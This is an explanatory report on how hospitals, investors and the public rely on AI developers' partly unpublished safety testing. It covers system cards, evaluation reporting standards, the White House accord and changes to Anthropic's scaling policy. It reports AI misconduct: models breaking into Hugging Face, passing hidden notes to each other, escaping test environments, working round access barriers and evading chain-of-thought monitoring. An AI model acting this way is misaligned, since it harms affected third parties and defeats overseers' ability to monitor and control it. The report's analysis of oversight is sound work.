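# How deployers and the public rely on AI developers' unpublished safety testing

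## What developers test, what they publish and who relies on it

Companies that train large AI models test them for danger before selling them. They check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions, and how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards. They then publish a summary, known as a system card, but keep most of the underlying material private. Hospitals, banks, investors and ordinary users rely on these summaries, or on someone else's reading of them, but very few can check the contents.

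In this report, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides when and how to release it. A deployer is an organisation that uses another company's model in its own product or work. A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its model will not or cannot do, or about the tests and protections applied to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the industry in nearly the same way, but also counts as a developer any firm that significantly extends a model's abilities, for instance by training it further.

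### From the developer to the patient

Several other organisations often stand between the developer and the person who types a question. For example, a hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about medicines, symptoms and appointments. It buys access through a cloud provider, which runs the model on its own servers and charges for each use, so the hospital has no dealings with the developer. The hospital's technical staff write standing instructions for the chatbot, connect it to the appointment system and a library of leaflets, and perhaps add a filter that blocks certain answers. What patients type and what their records contain also affect the replies.

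Real purchases can involve yet another company. TechTarget's *3 considerations for health systems adopting AI chatbots* reports that Hartford HealthCare launched its PatientGPT with K Health, a clinical AI company, and that Reid Health in Indiana adopted a chatbot from Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software.

Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain sees little beyond the components it manages. Their example is a support chatbot that a company offers its employees. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the combined text a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that label. His remark about a bad week ends up as a formal report on file. The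 language model did roughly what its developer intended, so a test of that model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Investors in developers, cloud providers or deployers mostly read the same public documents as everyone else, plus whatever they can negotiate to see. Affected third parties have even less information, since they have no contract with any of these companies and may not know that a model was involved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, is a recent example. In July 2026, models belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into its systems during safety testing, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The harm came before any release, so customers could not have prevented it by choosing a different product.

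### What developers test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Tests for dangerous capabilities support claims that a model *cannot* do something. Testers give the model problems in hacking, biology or chemistry and measure how far it gets. The developer then applies its safety framework, a written policy on which test results call for which protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its framework. OpenAI means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding required the company to tighten controls on both internal and outside use of the model. Anthropic, another large developer, reports in its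 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it ran tests under its own framework on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misbehaviour by the model itself.

Tests for harmful tendencies support claims that a model *will not* do something, even though it could. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model halfway through an office task meets a barrier, such as a message denying access, which it is supposed to respect. Astra looked for a way round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

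Developers also test safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, such as trained refusals, output filters and monitoring of use. Testers write prompts that try to talk the model out of its refusals, or they hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. The results depend heavily on how testers count. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks in an internal test, averaged over single queries. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an outside firm that specialises in this work, the estimated chance of at least one success within fifteen attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the older model. The two sets of attacks differ, but much of the difference between Astra's two results comes from the counting. A model that fails 0.21% of the time, at random, will fail at least once in fifteen attempts about 3% of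 the time. Attackers can usually try again, so for most purposes deployers need to know the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts.

### What stays unpublished

Developers sometimes give few details about how they reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and there is no standard for what an evaluation report must include. Public scorecards now compare developers on how much they disclose.

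Test prompts are the most obvious example of what developers leave unpublished. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations that real users had with its products, and it publishes the scores but not the conversations. There are decent reasons to withhold them, since the conversations are private, published tests soon end up in the training data of later models, and attackers would learn from some of the prompts. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists now, accept that many such details should stay confidential, and they note that developers already withhold how they model chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

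Developers publish fewer failed runs than successful ones. OpenAI describes four unflattering cases, in a few sentences each, from a large simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags. Earlier rounds of testing are harder to see. A developer may test a version, find a fault, retrain and test again. A reader who sees only the last round cannot tell how many came before it, or whether the retraining fixed the fault or just taught the model to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

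The version tested may also differ from the one sold. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator (a body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work), had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, had four business days, although the voluntary standard it follows states that twenty or more are often needed. SecureBio disclosed how long it had, which allowed NPR to report it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company sells one model under these two names, with different safeguards. A buyer therefore has to know which version a score applies to.

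Internal models, which a developer uses itself but has not released, are even harder for outsiders to assess because they cannot try them. When developers explain a decision to release a model, they usually give only their conclusion. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, reveals misconduct less often than its predecessor's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when told to. OpenAI still released the model because, it said, Astra respects security and safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can follow that reasoning but cannot tell from it how large a loss of monitoring would have stopped the release.

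### What the hospital receives

If the invented hospital's chatbot runs on Astra, which has a real system card, the procurement team ends up with perhaps four sets of documents.

The system card has the most information. It contains scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely a model answers health questions, and on a version for clinicians. It also contains results from simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, in which Astra did better than its predecessor. The safety framework covers catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, not whether a chatbot gives the right dose of paracetamol. The cloud provider supplies a product page with the model's name, version and price, certificates about data security, and terms of service that settle who pays if things go wrong. The sales team has returned the hospital's own questionnaire with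 links to these documents.

None of this shows how often the chatbot will give a patient a harmful answer. OpenAI chose its safety conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the scores cannot be converted into a rate for this hospital. HealthBench seems more relevant, but OpenAI considers the general version, which is nearer to patients' questions, to be approaching the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. The more informative version concerns clinicians, but the people using this chatbot are patients.

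The papers also do not establish which protections come with the purchase. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard prompt it uses in all its own products to discourage deception. The hospital's chatbot is not one of those products, so the hospital's staff will have to write a replacement. The scores for users under 18 assume that the protections for that age group are on, and a procurement officer would have to ask whether they are on for a fifteen-year-old who reaches the model through a hospital website. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. A hospital that signed a contract between those dates relied on the wrong scores, and would have learnt of the revision only by checking the card again.

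Hospitals can respond by running their own tests, and most say they do. In a survey by UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system, and the firm KLAS Research, 92% of organisations reported that they evaluate outside AI tools before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for doing so. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that the researchers interviewed 27 American health leaders in May and June 2026, so the 92% is probably 23 organisations out of 25. Some took "validation" to mean checking a workflow, while others took it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. Most tested with tools that came with their patient-record system or from a vendor. UPMC has built its own testing platform, which gives it some interest in the finding that others lack one. Even so, it is believable that nearly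 all organisations do some form of validation, ranging from a formal protocol to a short pilot.

### Four grades of safety claim

Sorting safety claims by what an outsider can do with them is useful, but it doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true, since an unsupported claim can still be accurate.

| Grade | What an outsider can do | Example from OpenAI's card for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Run the same test on the model | 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians |
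| Documented | Read how the developer ran the test and what it found | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks |
| Result only | Read a score, with little on how it came about | 99.99% resistance to users who try to override higher-priority instructions |
| Assertion | Read a statement | Encryption and enhanced access controls protect the stored model |

The HealthBench score shows how thoroughly outsiders can check a repeatable claim. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The excess of 1,185 characters lowers the score by about 3.5 points, to the stated 64.7. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the whole test if they use the same version and settings.

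Most of the claims that matter for safety rank lower. One example is the statement near the top of the card that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acts more reliably as its developer and users intend. The main figure supporting this statement comes from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both models generate that step again. Another AI system simulated the responses of the files and programs involved. An automated monitor then graded the outcome from 0 to 4, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither reached level 4.

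OpenAI published enough detail for readers to examine this claim. If the two models were equally prone to such conduct and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. However, the monitor judges misconduct by reading the model's chain of thought, and elsewhere in the same card OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 might therefore be misconduct that the monitor no longer detects. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for the older model. When OpenAI excludes the tasks where either model voiced such awareness, it still finds about 57% fewer serious flags. Checking whether the monitor missed misconduct would require the tasks, the transcripts and the monitor, which OpenAI keeps internal.

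The claim "better aligned" is even weaker for the hospital, because OpenAI presents the simulation mainly as evidence about risk within its own offices. The claim has almost no evidence behind it when applied to patients asking about their medicines.

### Why using the product does not settle the matter

Buyers who cannot judge a product beforehand can often judge it afterwards, but economists have studied what happens when they cannot. In his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons" (bad used cars), George Akerlof imagined sellers who know the quality of their cars and buyers who know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will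 sell. Those cars have an average quality of *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so nobody will pay *p*. Lowering the price drives out the better cars that remain, so no cars are sold at any price.

Brundage and colleagues see the same pressure among AI developers, since a careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less. The analogy is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know exactly what they are selling, whereas developers only partly understand their own models. The market has also not collapsed, since 93% of the health leaders in the survey had already deployed outside AI products. The effect is probably milder, with buyers rewarding what they can see, such as fluency, speed and price, and developers earning little from the part of safety that buyers can't see.

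The owner of a bad used car eventually finds out that it is bad. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that a buyer cannot assess even in normal use, which they called credence qualities. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was necessary. Car repairs can be similar, because the person who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair.

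The hospital will learn within days whether its chatbot books appointments correctly, but rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose 500 conversations a year touch on overdose or self-harm, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one such conversation in 10,000. The hospital then has about a 95% chance of a year without a dangerous answer. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still about 61%. The hospital would need many years to distinguish the two rates, and the cloud provider will have replaced the model long before then. This calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure, but a patient who follows bad advice at home may never mention the chatbot to anyone. Resistance to a determined attacker is even harder to observe, because a year without incident may only mean that nobody tried an attack.

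The hospital therefore has to take someone's word for part of what it buys. Patients do the same when a surgeon tells them their appendix must come out, and they are usually right to, partly because others can check the surgeon's work. A pathologist can examine the organ and colleagues can read the notes, so a surgeon who removed healthy appendixes year after year would risk exposure. This kind of deference is reasonable because a competent person with access to the evidence and no stake in the answer could discover an error, and those relying on the claim would hear of it while they could still act. Without such a check, the expert may be just as skilled and honest, but people would go on deferring whether the claim were true or false.

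For each claim it depends on, the hospital can ask who would find out if the claim were wrong. Any laboratory with access to Astra and a reason to look could find an error in the HealthBench score. Outsiders can criticise the design of the coding simulation, but only people with access to the records can find an error in the data. The hospital can't identify anyone outside OpenAI from its papers who would find out if the statement about encryption were false, and it might take a theft to show that it was.

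## The case for relying on the developer's own testing

The main reason to take a developer's word about safety is that the developer is usually the first to find out if a claim is wrong, and sometimes the only one who can. Developers and their defenders also argue that some results are too dangerous to publish, that outside review can't keep up with new releases, and that a company selling to businesses loses a great deal if its product turns out to be unsafe.

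### What only the developer can see

To find out what a model can do, testers often have to remove its safeguards. If the model refuses to help grow a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could have helped. The developer can test a version without refusal training or filters. It can also compare versions from different stages of training, search the training data for leaked test questions, and watch how the model behaves when the developer's staff use it. No customer has a collection of employees' tasks comparable to the one OpenAI used for its coding simulation.

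Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a plan to keep central logs of all the company's critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious conduct by insiders, including the models themselves. An outside body could hardly do this without working inside the company.

However, access helps only if the developer uses it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing, and that the models had been passing notes to one another for months. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside these companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".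 He added that the published tests may not represent how the companies use the models. The argument from access still holds, because no customer could have read those notes, but OpenAI had access to them and missed them.

### Results that are better kept private

Publishing some test results would help the people the tests are meant to guard against. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through four of the five steps in making a toxin. Publishing the details would show a poisoner which steps the model can help with and which one to learn elsewhere. A prompt that defeats a filter can be used in attacks until the developer repairs the filter, and may keep working against other companies' models after that. For models that could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes and share them with policymakers.

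Another reason for secrecy is that a full account of the tests can show rivals how a company trained its model. Confidentiality may also lead to better testing, because staff who expect every bad result to appear in the press may run fewer of the tests likely to produce one.

These reasons should not all matter equally to a hospital, because withholding a weapon recipe protects the public while withholding a training method mainly protects the company. Anthropic cites both public safety and intellectual property for redactions in its risk reports, and readers may not know which reason applies to a given passage. The danger of publishing a result is also a poor reason to withhold it from a specialist who has agreed to keep it confidential.

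### Speed and reputation

In the announcement of its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a long laboratory trial on biological risk. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish. An outside reviewer who needs weeks to gain access and learn the system faces the same problem. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that developers have technical knowledge that outsiders may lack, and that a regulation prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete.

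But the laboratory trial was slow even with the developer's support, so keeping the work in-house doesn't remove the delay. In-house testing is fastest when the tests are quick, and Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic can therefore no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, although passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high.

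Business examples make the argument from reputation clearer. KPMG, a large accountancy firm, is giving more than 276,000 employees access to Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic would lose a large customer if KPMG went elsewhere. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying "Safety is how trust is earned". It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay looks like a sacrifice, but it may have cost OpenAI little, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

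Voluntary policies have also produced safeguards. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for weapons-related content. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but outsiders can see that the other policies exist and can test the classifiers to some extent.

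Reputation protects customers mainly against failures that someone discovers and traces to the developer, so it offers little protection against many of the rare failures in the hospital's chatbot. Hugging Face discovered the break-in, but it was not involved as a customer, so it had no purchase to withhold.

### The White House accord

This view became American policy, to the extent that a voluntary document can be policy, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of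 Amazon, attended but did not sign. Both companies sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, so the hospital's developer may have signed while its cloud provider did not.

The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company then promises four layers of control:

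1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
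4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The accord is not enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but The National Law Review points out that it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test, or whether anyone must publish the results. The signatories accept only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

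The promise about auditors is also narrow, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer builds a monitor that catches only attempts to steal the model, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works, but the hospital would learn nothing about the model's advice on medicines. The hospital might not see the report, which goes to the developer's board. The National Law Review notes that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements that they passed.

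Supporters disagree about how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and said the aim was to give customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. It adds that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, and reads the accord as a move in the other direction.

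The companies have since agreed on dates. Officials met all six on 3 December (the White House listed SpaceX where the accord had xAI), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore arrive a month before the standards they are presumably there to check. If they helped write those standards, they would later be judging their own work. CNA lists no date for publishing an audit.

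### Who decides when testing is finished

A developer that tests its own model also decides when to stop, and every extra week of testing can delay a sale. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays the report and takes the word "reckless" from a current tester. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority, and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

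That reply could be right if automation speeds up testing enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team takes 60 days on average to find a serious fault, and that the chance of finding it is the same each day until it is found. Six months of testing would find it about 95% of the time, and five days about 8% of the time. If automation made the search ten times faster, five days would be enough about 57% of the time. To match six months of testing in five days, the search would have to be about 36 times faster. This is plausible for tests that consist of running thousands of prompts, but less plausible for tests of whether a novice can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. Testing a near-final version lets evaluators start earlier, but the last rounds of training may change something they have already checked.

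The figures for 2026 come from outside evaluators. Apollo Research and SecureBio each had less than a week with Astra, so short testing periods were still normal for them more than a year after the Financial Times report. OpenAI did at least commission a test for biological risk. No comparable figure for OpenAI's own staff seems to be public, and they may have tested Astra for much longer. A hospital reading the system card therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's internal testing has become shorter or longer since 2025.

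Longer testing would not remove the conflict of interest, because managers can overrule what testers find. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, staff had noticed a danger but lacked the authority to make anyone act on it. OpenAI does sometimes accept delays despite commercial pressure. Gioino reports that in late September the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment again, and it paused training for the second time in three months. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept a delay after an incident, but it is weaker evidence that a warning from staff would be enough.

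### Promises that the developer can rewrite

Outsiders who accept a developer's word often rely on its safety framework as well as its test results. But the developer can change that framework. Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy a good deal since the first version in September 2023.

Anthropic built that version on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need stricter safeguards. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next level of risk. Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Such a promise guards against weak standards, because a company that waits until its new model is ready to sell has a reason to set a standard the model already meets.

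In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated", and that since an October 2024 revision the levels had referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, with no requirement to define future ones in advance. Anthropic later added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model is close to the next level, and that these were missing.

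Obsolete seems to have had the stronger argument. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its higher levels were still "largely undefined" because it had found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That is a sensible reason for not having written them, but Anthropic had told outsiders to expect them by a certain point. The removal of that promise was also hard to notice, because Anthropic's main list of versions did not mention it, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

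Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which could mean halting development until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It won't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

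Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but found that models could come close to one before anyone could show whether they had crossed it. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept to its levels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

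These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer repeated in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument may well be correct. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation. That is probably more honest than waiting to break the promise under pressure, but it means that people who had relied on the pledge lost it before it was ever needed.

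How much they were entitled to rely on it is less clear. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. Readers of the post on LessWrong argued over an older description of if-then commitments, in which a developer would delay its work "if needed". One thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". A careful lawyer would have found the warning in Anthropic's policy, but a hospital's procurement team would probably have believed that the company would stop work if needed.

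Outsiders also gained from version 3.0. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It also promises an outside review in some circumstances, although none of its models required one in February. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

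These promises can be revised in the same way. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Customers have no part in this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, so a hospital that read version 3.0 in March would have been at least two versions behind by mid-July.

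## The case for publishing the tests

Some people think developers should publish their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results themselves. Customers could then rely on evidence instead of promises that a developer can rewrite. Few hospitals would read such a report closely, but they wouldn't all need to. A virologist at a university or an engineer at a rival company could find a mistake and tell everyone else, without needing a contract with the developer or its permission.

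For example, OpenAI reported that o3, which it released in April 2025, and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also stated that it had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the first version may have been too easy to show the difference. The equal scores could have led a reader to conclude that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice, which came out after its report, but it had published enough for others to see which version it had used.

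### What a usable report contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, charities and AI companies. Most of the criteria would suit other safety tests too. A reader deciding whether to rely on a result mainly needs six things:

1. The exact version of the model that the developer tested, so that a buyer can tell whether it is the one on sale.
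2. The method, including the number and type of questions, an example, how the testers prompted the model and who or what graded the answers.
3. The number of trials and the margin of error. A model that passes 8 trials out of 10 could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it passes 800 out of 1,000, the range is about 77% to 82%.
4. A human comparison, such as the score of a biology student or a working virologist.
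5. The result that would have changed the developer's decision, preferably fixed before the test.
6. Scores with and without safeguards.

Real reports often fall short of this. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human comparison, readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.

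Developers most often leave out the fifth item. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer decides before testing that a score below 60%, roughly what a science undergraduate would get, is strong evidence that the model can't give expert help in a laboratory. A higher score would lead to more tests. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can see the score first and then explain why it is acceptable. Reed and colleagues examined the reports for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and found that none included an example question or the result that would have overturned its conclusions.

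For the best-reported test in each of the three reports, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. The researchers picked these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies probably did worse. They also graded the companies against a standard they had helped to write, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment first.

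### Why one score is not enough

A score without safeguards shows what a model could do, and a score with them shows how often it refuses or complies. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR AI, compared company reports and found that most gave only one of these scores. OpenAI gave both for o1. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term or reporting how well the finished models refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta wrote that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, and reported little else. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

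The researchers then tested four models themselves. They first asked chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Next, they rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
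| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged by the first column alone, o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests. o1 looks about as risky as Gemini 1.5 Pro in the second column, although an attacker who got around o1's refusals would have a much more knowledgeable assistant. Developers need the first score to decide how well to protect a model against theft, because a thief can remove its safeguards. The first score matters for the same reason when anyone can download and modify a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

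FAR AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry score is only a stand-in for what those versions could do. Making a weapon also takes much more than knowing some chemistry, and all four models are now old. But the argument for publishing both scores doesn't depend on these numbers.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have produced since 2023, covers much more than safety. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people get access to it and use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers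 compiled reports for six others from public information.

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and was the only company to give enough detail for others to reproduce its training data. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

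The fall from 58 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The other nine averaged about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from adding companies that scored badly. The rest comes from stricter marking, the loss of some companies scored in 2024 and a real decline, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

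Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

A company's total score is also a fairly weak measure of its safety testing, since only ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with risks and safeguards built into the model. On those, the researchers found that companies usually published some results but seldom enough for anyone to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may look more capable or better behaved than it is. The scores are also ageing. This edition covers models such as o3 and Grok 3, and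 Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the latest in October 2026.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

A separate rating for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, examines what companies promise to do about dangerous results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rates the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got less credit for writing that it "may consider" a step than for committing to it.

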